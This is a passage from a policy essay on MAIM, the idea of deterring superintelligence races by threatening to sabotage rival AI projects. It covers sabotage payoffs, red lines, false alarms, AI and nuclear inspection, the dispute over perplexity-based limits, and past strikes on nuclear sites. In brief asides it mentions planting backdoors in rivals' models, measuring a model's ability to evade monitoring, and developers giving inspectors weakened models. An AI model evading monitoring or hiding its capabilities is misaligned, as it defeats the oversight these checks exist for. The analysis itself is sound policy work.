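Suppose that success is worth 100 to the builder (V) and racing costs it 10 (K), both invented numbers. Without added punishment, a builder that sees an 80% chance of sabotage still expects a net gain of 20 − 10 = 10, so it races. The chance of sabotage would have to exceed 90% to deter it. If the builder also expects a punishment of 50 (C) when sabotage succeeds, a chance above 60% is enough. The general threshold is (V − K) ÷ (V + C).

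| Situation | V | K | C | Success rate needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The builder loses only the project | 100 | 10 | 0 | above 90% |
| Moderate added punishment | 100 | 10 | 50 | above 60% |
| Severe added punishment | 100 | 10 | 200 | above 30% |
| A much more expensive project | 100 | 40 | 0 | above 60% |
| A much larger prize, moderate punishment | 1,000 | 10 | 50 | above 94% |

So Rehman and colleagues are largely right about sabotage that only destroys the project. The builder risks only K by trying, so only near-certain failure will deter it. The last row is especially awkward for MAIM, because *Superintelligence Strategy* describes the prize as something close to world domination, and the larger the prize, the harder it is to deter anyone from pursuing it.

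Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if a rival insists on racing. States can threaten to sabotage only the most dangerous methods, above all fully automated AI research, so that the rival prefers slower ones. Suppose the automated route is worth 100 if it succeeds but has a 70% chance of being sabotaged. A slower route, which other states mostly tolerate, is worth 60 and has a 10% chance of being sabotaged. Each costs 10 to build. The expected value is 30 − 10 = 20 for the automated route and 54 − 10 = 44 for the slower one. The rival therefore chooses the slower route, although the threat would not have made it quit if the automated route were its only option, because 20 is still better than nothing. This is the best argument for MAIM, though it claims less than the original one and requires states to be able to tell the two routes apart.

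They also reply, less convincingly, that a determined builder would have to spend heavily on hardening its project, which leaves less for research. If hardening raises K from 10 to 25, the threshold falls from 90% to 75%. But hardening also makes sabotage less likely to succeed. If q falls from 80% to 50%, the builder's expected gain rises from 10 to 25, even after the extra spending.

The formula also leaves out what the rival does if the builder stops. Suppose that if the builder stops alone, the rival has a 50% chance of reaching superintelligence first, and that the builder would lose 200 if that happened. Racing then wins the prize and also avoids an expected loss of 100. With C at 50, the threshold rises from 60% to 76%. A threat of sabotage therefore works better when the state making it holds back too, which is Schelling's point about reassurance.

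Governments do not simply maximise expected gains, and this may help MAIM work. David Abecassis notes in *Refining MAIM* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) that cautious leaders may turn down a gamble with favourable odds if it could cost them a huge investment or start a war. But a government that expects its rival to dominate it faces a loss, which makes caution less likely.

### Sabotage that only delays

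Abecassis thinks successful sabotage would mostly postpone the prize, whereas the formula assumes it would destroy it. Developers watch their training runs closely, so they would probably notice tampering and could restart from an earlier copy. Malware that destroys chips would have to reach many kinds of hardware, run by different organisations, before somebody switched off the power. Even Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have affected.

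He also draws on tabletop exercises in which players act as the American and Chinese governments. The two sides commonly sabotage and slow each other's projects, but at the time of writing he had never seen a game in which spying, cyberattacks or even missile strikes halted AI development. This is weak evidence, because somebody has to make up the effects of the attacks, and he admits the sample is small.

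If sabotage only delays a project, cutting the prize from 100 to 60 instead of to nothing, a builder certain to be sabotaged still gains 60 − 10 = 50. Deterring it then requires an added punishment of more than 50. Abecassis concludes that MAIM would shift from denial, which is relatively stable, towards punishment, including attacks on targets unrelated to AI.

Delay may still be enough for the saboteur if it uses the time to catch up. Delaney suggests that saboteurs could also plant backdoors in a rival's models, or merely claim to have done so. A government that did not trust its own AI would hesitate to connect it to weapons and could hardly use it to dominate anyone. AISI's tests of OpenAI's models suggest that breaking into networks is getting easier, but stopping the work that depends on a network is much harder than getting into it.

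### Would a state carry out the threat?

Mazarr and his RAND colleagues doubt that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. MAIM's defenders want to disable only one project in a few very large data centres, rather than a whole country's AI industry. The RAND objection becomes stronger if developers spread their work across more sites.

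Wildeford and Delaney point out that the threat of retaliation can also deter sabotage. Washington has not ruled out a nuclear response to a cyberattack, so China's leaders might prefer to risk American domination than to launch one. A missile strike would be even more dangerous, because Washington apparently could not be sure that long-range missiles fired by China at American data centres were not nuclear.

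Some people want to make this counter-threat explicit. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, includes a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage of American AI that commits to responses such as sanctions. The public version would be deliberately less specific than the classified one. The defender who replied to Wildeford and Delaney calls a threat of all-out retaliation against saboteurs "effective hardening", and accepts that it is plausible and destabilising. If the threat worked, deterrence would protect the builder's bid for dominance.

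Whether a state sabotages a rival's AI project also depends on how much it fears that project. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) lists three things about which America's adversaries may be uncertain: whether AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, whether the United States is about to get one, and whether it would use that advantage to destroy their independence. Suppose China's leaders give each a 50% chance, assuming the ones before it are true. The chance of all three is then 12.5%. If they rate the harm of losing their independence at 1,000, the expected harm is 125, and sabotage with an 80% chance of success would reduce it by 100. If sabotage also carries an 8% chance of a nuclear war that they rate as equally harmful, it adds an expected harm of 80, so they go ahead by a small margin. If they lower any one of the three estimates to 25%, sabotage reduces the expected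 harm by only 50, and they hold back.

Patell and Guest want the United States to influence the last of these guesses by showing restraint. It could, for example, write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications that govern its models' behaviour. They acknowledge that an aggressive government could pretend to be restrained until it had the power to stop pretending, and that a restrained one could change its mind or lose an election. They think restraint is hard to make credible if an American advantage is certain, but easier if the advantage is uncertain, which they consider more realistic. Hendrycks and Khoja think states cannot trust each other on this at all. The two strategies also conflict, because a China that felt reassured would be less likely to carry out its threats.

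### Whether MAIM adds to the danger

Rehman and colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side studies the other's progress with near-paranoid intensity. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes how this could end in war. Each government thinks its rival sees it as close to superintelligence and will therefore attack, so it concludes that it should attack first. This is Schelling's reciprocal fear of surprise attack, applied to data centres instead of bombers. Spying adds to the tension because agents who monitor a rival's progress can also steal secrets that help their own side get ahead.

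Even milder forms of sabotage, such as secret cyberattacks, could lead to war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that after such attacks, a government might enter a confrontation without knowing that its systems were already compromised. Both sides could then go to war expecting to win.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself. They argue that states will want to sabotage each other whatever anyone recommends, and that clear escalation ladders and regular talks would at least make this less chaotic. Their reply depends on that forecast being right. Burdette and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, set out the conditions that push states towards preventive attack. Patell and Guest place them at the low extreme on how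 likely such attacks are, and Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high extreme. If preventive attacks are unlikely, a policy of preparing for them creates much of the danger it is supposed to manage.

The word "mutual" also fits some states better than others. The United States and China each have AI projects that the other could wreck. Russia has little to lose from such sabotage, and Delaney thinks it may have more reason than China to sabotage others because it cannot compete. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country in Russia's position might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

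### Hardened and scattered computing

MAIM depends on AI projects staying easy to damage. Wildeford and Delaney expect that a determined state could put data centres underground, or split training among many sites so that no single strike would set it back much. Arnold counts at least a dozen American developers of frontier models, some working at several locations. He objects that the proposal answers this problem with AI-assisted verification tools that nobody has built yet.

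Defenders of this strategy reply that today's projects are concentrated and that protecting them would take years. States could also agree to keep their computing in a few places, or threaten to attack an underground data centre while it was being built. But carrying out that threat would mean striking earlier, with less evidence of what the site was for.

Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more sympathetic to deterrence than to racing, but in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) they warn that AI projects may become resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage. The threat would then rest on missiles alone, an arrangement they consider dangerously unstable. Better computer security would have removed the less violent options and left the most violent ones.

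Researchers at RAND have recommended nearly the opposite of MAIM. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the American AI industry resilient to deter conflict and sustain progress. Mazarr proposes hiding, dispersing and hardening parts of the industry, staying level with China, and having both governments promise not to attack each other's AI.

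These plans borrow from the Cold War practice of protecting missiles, which preserved a country's ability to retaliate. Protecting a data centre instead preserves a country's ability to build the AI its rival fears. This difference may not matter if Mazarr is right that superintelligence will arrive unevenly, in many small steps, without ever giving the leader a chance to dominate. If he is wrong, the result is what Hendrycks and Khoja fear most, a secretive and heavily defended race that neither side can interrupt without going to war.

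Delaney suggests that people who favour MAIM should oppose the highest level of cybersecurity for AI developers, so that rival states can monitor and break into their systems. But weaker security may also let in criminals. A developer could in theory keep out criminals but not Chinese intelligence, though that level of security is hard to achieve in practice.

### How likely is it?

Delaney estimates about a 25% chance that MAIM will slow AI development by at least six months. For simplicity, he assumes that the United States leads and China threatens sabotage. He breaks the forecast into three claims, each conditional on the ones before it.

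- **China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence: about 70%.** China has capable spies and will probably have months or years to notice what is happening. But many influential people there doubt that today's language models lead to superintelligence, and even an early superintelligence would struggle to disable China's nuclear weapons.
- **China will then sabotage American AI enough to delay it by at least six months: about 60%.** Survival comes before almost everything else for a government. Against this, China may fear escalation, or expect to catch up by copying or stealing American models. Attacks on civilian data centres are also far outside normal behaviour between states.
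- **The United States will back down instead of risking a world war: about 60%.** American voters have little interest in world domination and a strong interest in avoiding nuclear war, and China would probably accept limits on its own AI in return. But Washington might think China was bluffing, since many of its past "final warnings" came to nothing, or hawks might treat any deal as surrender.

Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25%. These are one researcher's judgements, and small changes to them change the product a lot: three claims at 80% would give 51%, and three at 50% would give 12.5%. The total is probably also too low as an estimate of deterrence, because Delaney's second claim requires attacks that cause a delay. The threat would have worked best if the United States never raced and China never attacked. Delaney mentions this possibility but doesn't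 give it a separate probability.

A formal model gives some support to the forecast that rivals will sabotage each other's AI projects, but very little to the hope that the threat of sabotage will deter them. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) treats the contest between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, though both would gain from cooperating. Cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is for both to sabotage each other. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or the option of a pre-emptive strike makes the rivalry less stable. When deterrence works, nobody has to carry out the threat, but in Root's basic game both sides do, much as the players did in Abecassis's exercises. The outlook improves only when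 Root adds dangers that build up for both countries, such as misuse and loss of control, which could give them reason to cooperate.

Whether states should want MAIM is a separate question, which for Delaney depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how much a slowdown would improve the odds of making superintelligence safe, and how a future shared with China compares with one that the United States dominates. Someone who thinks safety is nearly hopeless without a long pause may accept some risk of war to get one, while someone who expects the safety problem to be solved anyway has little reason to.

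### Force inside an agreement

The idea of attacking data centres is older than MAIM. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky called in TIME for an international moratorium on frontier AI and said its members should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) turns a similar idea into a draft treaty. Its "Protective Actions" include narrowly targeted airstrikes as a last resort after diplomacy has failed, and these must stop once the threat is gone. The paper argues that clear consequences deter better and that written limits make the power harder to abuse.

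A state that complied with such a treaty would know what was forbidden and that its rivals had given up the same thing. MAIM offers neither assurance at the start. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that wary governments would not sign a treaty unless they could already detect and stop violations, so the threat has to come first and the agreement can grow out of it. Nuclear arms control did develop between states that could already destroy each other, but those states did not have to attack each other's laboratories to reach agreements.

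## Red lines, warning time and inspection

A government has to notice a dangerous AI project, and have some idea of what counts as dangerous, before it can sabotage the project or enforce a treaty against it. A red line is an act that a state says, or lets others infer, will bring a forceful response. Red lines suit nuclear weapons better than they suit AI.

### Explosions and gradual progress

Nuclear tests and missile launches are distinct events with definite dates. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and within days an American aircraft collected radioactive dust from the explosion over the North Pacific. Seismometers detect underground tests from thousands of kilometres away, and satellites detect missile launches.

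Superintelligence is unlikely to arrive on a single identifiable date, because each new model tends to be only somewhat better than the last. Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear retaliation dependable, including a clear red line and an attack that the victim can see coming, and they think AI lacks both. A rival might photograph every data centre in a country and still not know what the models inside can do.

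This contrast is slightly unfair, because it compares the use of a nuclear weapon with the development of AI. Bomb programmes are also gradual and secret. In 1948 the CIA thought 1953 the most likely year for the first Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. Outsiders can, however, measure some parts of a bomb programme. In September 2012 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told the United Nations that Iran must not accumulate enough medium-enriched uranium to make a bomb after further enrichment. International inspectors reported the size of the stockpile every three months, and Iran kept it below that amount. Nobody outside Tehran knows how much the threat influenced Iran, but both governments had the inspectors' figures.

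### Automated AI research as the red line

The red line proposed under MAIM is the start of "intelligence recursion", which Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish from research in which AI only assists people. If a rival state had a huge fleet of AI systems developing the next generation by themselves, they argue, disruption would clearly be warranted.

Companies are approaching this line gradually. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that, of the research tasks given to the company's agents that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 23% unaided in March and 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Part of the rise may come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate. The agents also performed unevenly, succeeding at 79% of checks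 on training runs but failing at 75% of the harder coding tasks, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

A rise from 23% to 46% in seven months is a little over three percentage points a month. A Chinese analyst with perfect access to these figures would have found no month in which OpenAI went from assisted research to automated research. The closest thing to a step appears in interviews with OpenAI's staff, who credited people with the ideas they were asked about behind GPT-6 Astra, but said the company's coding agent had helped generate key insights for training GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

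Other measures from the same months give quite different impressions. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, where "leading" means doing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The evaluation organisation METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, and thought AI assistance probably explained most of the speed-up. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) is much more sceptical. It compares two estimates of the length of task, in human working time, that AI can finish with 80% reliability. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives 26.7 hours for 1 September, which is 133 times the roughly 12 minutes that Naam derives from OpenAI's internal work. Both estimates may be right for the work they measure,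 because benchmark tasks are tidier than office work. But a government that planned to attack once AI could reliably do a day's research would have attacked if it used the benchmark estimate, and not if it used Naam's.

### Small steps and short warning

Schelling described a child who has been told not to go into the water. The child sits on the bank with bare feet in the water, then stands up, then wades a little, and no single move is worth a quarrel. Wildeford and Delaney call the AI version the salami-slicing problem. If the United States moves gradually towards superintelligence, each advance looks much like the one China tolerated the month before.

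The opposite worry is that the last part will go too fast. Warning time is the interval between the first recognisable sign of danger and the moment when it is too late to act. Nuclear deterrence depends on it less than people tend to assume. An intercontinental missile arrives in about half an hour, but a country with submarines at sea can retaliate the next day, so it doesn't have to act on the warning. However, a state that relies on sabotage needs enough warning to act before the rival finishes.

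David Abecassis argues that automated research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, which would make the red line useless. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections say the process would take months to years. Suppose, for illustration, that spies need six weeks to confirm that automated research has begun, the government needs two weeks to decide, and the saboteurs need four weeks to get into position. This 12-week response would be fast enough if the process takes a year but too slow if it takes a month. Nobody has observed such a process, so neither side can show that its estimate is right.

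If automated research turns out to be too close to superintelligence, Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that states could draw an earlier line with a wider safety margin, supported by better inspection. But an earlier line would forbid more ordinary work. A line at "AI completes half of short research tasks" would be within a few months of where OpenAI already stood in October 2026, and OpenAI would hardly accept that a foreign power was entitled to bomb it for that work.

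*Towards mutually assured cooperation*, an essay that argues for a shared international AI programme, says that people will probably recognise the decisive moment only in hindsight. States that expect to miss that moment have a reason to strike well before it, on weaker evidence.

### Whether vague lines can deter

Defenders of MAIM argue that deterrence can work without a precise line. States already use vague ones, such as the threat of nuclear retaliation for severe cyberattacks. Hendrycks and Khoja add that the law constrains people with words like "reasonable". They consider tax law, one of the few areas that avoids such words, particularly fragile, presumably because a precise rule shows people exactly how far they can go. But they agree that a threat triggered by "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, usually taken to mean AI that matches people at most tasks) would not shape anyone's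 expectations, because the term is too empty.

A vague red line probably makes a careful builder stay further back. But "reasonable" works in law because courts have spent centuries deciding what it covers, and a person in doubt can ask a lawyer. The United States and China have no court to decide what a red line covers. A vague line also provides little reassurance, Schelling's other requirement, because a builder who doesn't know where the line is can't be sure of being safe behind it.

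Hendrycks and Khoja's answer is continual talks between governments. If talks fail, a state can use the early rungs of the sabotage ladder to signal that its rival has gone too far. For example, if a developer's training run collapses and it then receives a private message from Beijing, it learns something about where China's line is.

Without the quiet message, the developer may learn nothing from the sabotage. Large training runs often break down because of faulty chips and software bugs, and the sabotage least likely to start a war is the kind that looks most like an accident. A clear warning, however, reveals where the developer is vulnerable, so the saboteur can communicate through escalation only by giving up some secrecy and probably a way in that it would have liked to keep.

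### False alarms

Vague red lines and poor visibility make mistakes likely, and false alarms can outnumber real detections even when most projects are judged correctly. Suppose the world has 200 large AI projects, and ten of them (5%) are secret bids for dominance. If a rival's intelligence services correctly flag 80% of the bids and wrongly flag 10% of the other projects, they flag eight bids and 19 harmless projects. Only eight of the 27 flagged projects, or about 30%, are real bids.

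| Share of projects that are bids | Bids flagged | Harmless projects flagged | Flagged projects that are real bids |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 10% | 30% |
| 5% | 95% | 10% | 33% |
| 5% | 80% | 2% | 68% |
| 1% | 80% | 10% | 7% |
| 20% | 80% | 10% | 67% |

Spies who get better at spotting real bids barely improve the result, because most errors are false alarms about harmless projects, which far outnumber real bids. Getting better at clearing harmless projects improves it a lot, as does adding a second source of equal quality. If the second source makes its mistakes independently of the first, a project flagged by both has about a 77% chance of being a real bid. But both sources flag only 64% of real bids, and waiting for the second uses up warning time. The sources may also not be independent, if both rely on satellite pictures of the same building.

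A frightened government might still attack if it saw only a 30% chance that the bid was real. In the earlier example, China's leaders rated the loss of their independence at 1,000, gave sabotage an 80% chance of success and put the expected harm from a resulting nuclear war at 80. If a real bid would certainly end their independence, sabotage is worthwhile whenever the chance that the bid is real exceeds 80 ÷ (0.8 × 1,000), or 10%. At 30%, they would therefore attack, knowing that most such projects were harmless.

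That would undermine the best argument for MAIM, which is that rivals will mostly leave a builder alone if it chooses a slower, safer method. In the example of the two routes, the builder chose the slower one because rivals sabotaged it only 10% of the time. If mistakes pushed that rate above 50%, the automated route would become the better choice, and the threat of sabotage would encourage builders to take the route it was meant to deter.

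### What nuclear inspectors counted

Agreed inspection mainly serves to clear harmless projects, and the nuclear powers took decades to accept much of it. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) begins with the early 1963 negotiations over a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the site. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven.

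To illustrate the difference, suppose that seismometers recorded 100 doubtful tremors in a year, and that ten were secret tests. Inspectors who visited three at random would have a 27% chance of finding at least one test. With seven visits the chance would be 53%. Seismologists could not say whether either chance was high enough, because that depends on how much harm a few undetected tests would do and on what else the inspectors might see. Daley calls both figures political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. The two governments also disagreed about other things. The treaty they signed that year banned tests in the air, under water and in space, but left out underground tests, the only kind that needed intrusive inspection.

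The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 went much further. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and by 1991 they had destroyed 2,692. Each side declared where its missiles were, and the other side checked the declarations and watched the destruction. Short-notice visits continued for years, with up to 20 a year at first. Inspectors also lived outside a missile factory in each country. The Soviet factory, in Votkinsk, still made a permitted long-range missile that looked like a banned one from the outside, so the Americans installed an X-ray scanner to check what was leaving.

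Missiles were well suited to inspection because they are large, come from a few factories and cannot be restored once destroyed. The total ban also helped, since finding a single missile proved a violation and nobody had to know the exact number. Inspections ended in 2001 under the treaty's terms. When the United States later accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, Russia denied it, and no inspector could settle the dispute. The United States withdrew in 2019.

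### What inspectors could count in AI

Chips are the closest equivalent to missiles. A few companies make the best ones, and states could keep a register of who owns how many and send inspectors to check. Some states already apply related export controls. A register would miss smuggled chips and wouldn't show how owners use the rest. A small hidden stock also matters more than a few hidden missiles would. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes 100,000 chips about 29 days. A secret site with a tenth as many chips could finish the same run in about 290 days.

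Power use is harder to hide, because a large data centre needs its own substations and cooling plant, which satellites can see. But electricity use looks much the same whether the chips are training a new model, answering customers' questions or doing AI research. A developer could also spread its work over many smaller sites.

In Daley's model agreement, the United States and China announce in advance any training run above a set amount of computation. Cloud providers and laboratories keep tamper-proof records, which a joint secretariat compares with the chip inventories. If something doesn't match, the secretariat asks for access to a site. The chips might also use cryptography to confirm what they had been doing without revealing the details. The agreement would give each side warning without limiting training runs. Daley considers this weaker than a cap but more attainable.

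Better methods would make any fixed threshold less effective over time. If they cut the computation needed for a given ability by two thirds each year, then after two years a developer could reach the ability that once took 10²⁶ operations with about 10²⁵, and would not have to declare the run. A more basic problem is that automated AI research, MAIM's main red line, consists largely of running thousands of copies of existing models. A country could therefore cross that line well before starting a run large enough to declare. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes figures that track this automation more closely: how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents and how the company divides its computing power. These would have shown the change, but they depend on the company's own records and, in part, on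 Claude's ratings of the work.

Rivals fear a model's capabilities, and inspectors could test for these directly. But they could test only the models they knew about, and a developer could give them a weakened version or add the dangerous ability through further training after the visit.

In a 2023 study of nuclear verification and its lessons for AI treaties, Mauricio Baker concluded that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of checking AI projects that need thousands of specialised chips would shrink to a level that nuclear arms control had managed. Baker wanted states to develop ways of checking hardware without exposing secrets, and to build a partial inspection system early so that they could close its gaps quickly if the political will appeared. A longer 2025 report by Baker and colleagues describes six largely independent layers of checking, including security features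 built into chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and people such as whistleblowers. Overlapping checks are a sensible answer to the false-alarm problem because, like a second source, they can confirm or contradict a warning. Baker and colleagues also say that much of the technology has yet to be built or tested against a determined cheat.

### Assurance and secrecy

Inspectors who learn enough to be reassured may also learn things that help their own side. Daley takes this point from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who use it to explain why arms control is so rare. At Votkinsk, the Americans needed to know only which missile was in the box. An inspector checking whether a training run is dangerous may have to look at the methods that make it efficient, and those methods are what competitors most want to steal.

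Daley thinks AI makes this worse because progress on one problem can aggravate another. Better analysis software helps inspectors find violations in a set of chip records, but it also lets them infer more about everything else in those records, so the host has reason to hand over less. Domestic opponents of the agreement can then cite the remaining uncertainty to demand more access.

A friendly inspection in the autumn of 2026 ran into the same trouble. Anthropic gave METR a high level of access to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information that could help other developers. METR had seen the evidence itself and could still publish its main conclusions, but much of that evidence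 had several plausible interpretations. Inspection between rival states would be harder, because the inspector would work for a competitor, and Anthropic made its redactions to keep information from competitors. Anthropic now plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams.

Daley's bargain also depends on what both governments believe about the race. Each gains from knowing what the other is doing if neither expects a small lead to last. But if they believe a large lead could be permanent and decisive, the leader has little reason to take part, because warning the other side would give up some of its advantage. This is awkward for MAIM, which assumes that a lead can be decisive. Hendrycks and Khoja would say that the threat of sabotage gives the leader a reason to take part. Nuclear history offers them some support. Hatz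 cites an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the non-proliferation treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other, though that vulnerability came from weapons both of them could count.

### A dispute over what to count

In late 2026 two American companies argued publicly about measuring AI progress. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed a common measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Pachocki had called in September for the industry to slow down. A slowdown requires a way to tell how fast everyone is going.

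Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. For each word or fragment of a word, the model gives a probability to what actually comes next. The average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities is the log-perplexity, also called the loss, and lower is better:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ

where N is the number of fragments and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the correct one. A model that always gives the right fragment a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, as if it were guessing between two equally likely continuations.

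overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the company's figures. GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. With natural logarithms, that is a fall in perplexity from 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to 2.1 for the mathematician and 2.0 for whatever comes next. Pachocki's case for the measure is that most other techniques only harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict. It also has an advantage over counting computation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a comment from someone at METR that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently, which a count of chips or operations would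 miss and perplexity would register.

On 30 November Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a policy based on the measure. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Laboratories would agree on a series of thresholds and pass each one only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, and the first would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

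Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed the disclosure and published Anthropic's own curve, but objected to loss as the basis for a limit. Loss describes a model after its first stage of training, when it has only learned to predict text. It doesn't reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks such as solving problems and writing code, and is rewarded for success.

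The examples in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, undermine OpenAI's proposal. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability. Among OpenAI's own models, GPT-4.5 had a loss of about 0.876 and scored 137. o3, which had much more reinforcement learning, scored 149 despite a worse loss of about 0.902. A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3.

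Kaplan also objects that developers can shift the number by changing how they train or how they format the test, and that a cap on loss would push them towards reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. This has happened in arms control. The 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile launchers but not warheads, and both sides went on fitting several warheads to each missile.

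Kaplan would combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. That would leave fewer gaps, but somebody would have to decide what to do when the measures disagreed, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's measures already do. The companies' positions are closer than the exchange suggests, because Pachocki, in Kaplan's paraphrase, had proposed limits based on loss "and other measurements".

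Either version faces a practical obstacle. OpenAI measures its models on its own internal source code (Cornelißen, 2026, *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen*), and Anthropic uses its own code too, so outsiders can compare how fast the two curves fall but not how high they are. A common limit would need a common test text, kept secret so that developers could not train on it. Whoever held the text would need access to each company's newest model before release. The Chinese and American governments would each have to let that person into their country's laboratories, which is much more access than Khrushchev refused to grant in 1963.

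## What attacks on nuclear programmes achieved

Governments that could not get inspectors into a rival's nuclear sites have sometimes bombed the sites instead. MAIM resembles these attacks more than it resembles the Cold War stand-off. The United States and Israel bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025, and that September Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM to American efforts against Iran. The two countries went to war with Iran again in February 2026, so there is now much more evidence to judge the comparison by.

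A bomb needs either plutonium, which forms in reactor fuel, or highly enriched uranium, which now usually comes from centrifuges, so attackers have mostly targeted reactors and enrichment plants. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear facilities or materials in states without nuclear weapons. The earliest were in occupied Norway, at the only plant that could supply German physicists with the heavy water their reactor design needed. Even in the middle of a world war, the Allies needed several attempts against this single target. British commandos failed to destroy it in 1942. Hundreds of bombs set production back by a few months in November 1943, and saboteurs sank the ferry when the Germans tried to ship the heavy water out in 1944.

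### Osirak and al-Kibar

Osirak was a French-built research reactor near Baghdad. According to Time's *Attack*, unidentified men blew up its core in a French factory in April 1979, three days before it was due to leave for Iraq. Iranian jets damaged the site slightly in September 1980. Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor in June 1981, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, said that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have produced "three, four, five bombs".

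It is doubtful that the Osirak reactor, which Israel bombed in 1981, would have given Iraq a bomb. It was poorly suited to making plutonium, international inspectors had access to it, and France had promised to shut it down if Iraq misused it. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011), which draws on new Iraqi sources, finds that the attack set off a new, secret weapons programme but also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. The study describes the earlier effort as "both directionless and disorganized" (quoted by USC Dornsife). By 1991 Iraq was on the threshold of a bomb. A declassified State Department assessment, described in The Independent (2021), had called the raid a temporary setback and predicted that Iraq would spend years evading inspectors.

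Iraq did not build a bomb in the ten years after the raid on Osirak, but it is not clear how many of those years were due to the raid. Without it, Saddam might have pursued a bomb slowly, or he might have trained his scientists at Osirak and then bought a better reactor. The 1991 Gulf War interrupted the secret programme, though not through bombing alone. Many American bombs missed, and some plants survived because the United States did not know about them. After Iraq's defeat, inspectors found and dismantled much of what remained.

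Syria is a better case for prevention. In September 2007 Israel bombed a reactor at al-Kibar that Syria was building with North Korean help and had not yet started up. Israel's prime minister had first asked George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush thought the American air force could manage "no sweat", but feared the political damage of bombing a country without warning. Few governments condemned Israel. Syria bulldozed the ruins, apparently to keep inspectors from learning more, and is not known to have tried again before civil war broke out in 2011.

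Syria had one reactor and depended on foreigners to build it. Syria had never admitted that the reactor existed, and Israel did not officially acknowledge the raid for more than ten years, so the Syrian government risked little embarrassment by not retaliating.

### Stuxnet

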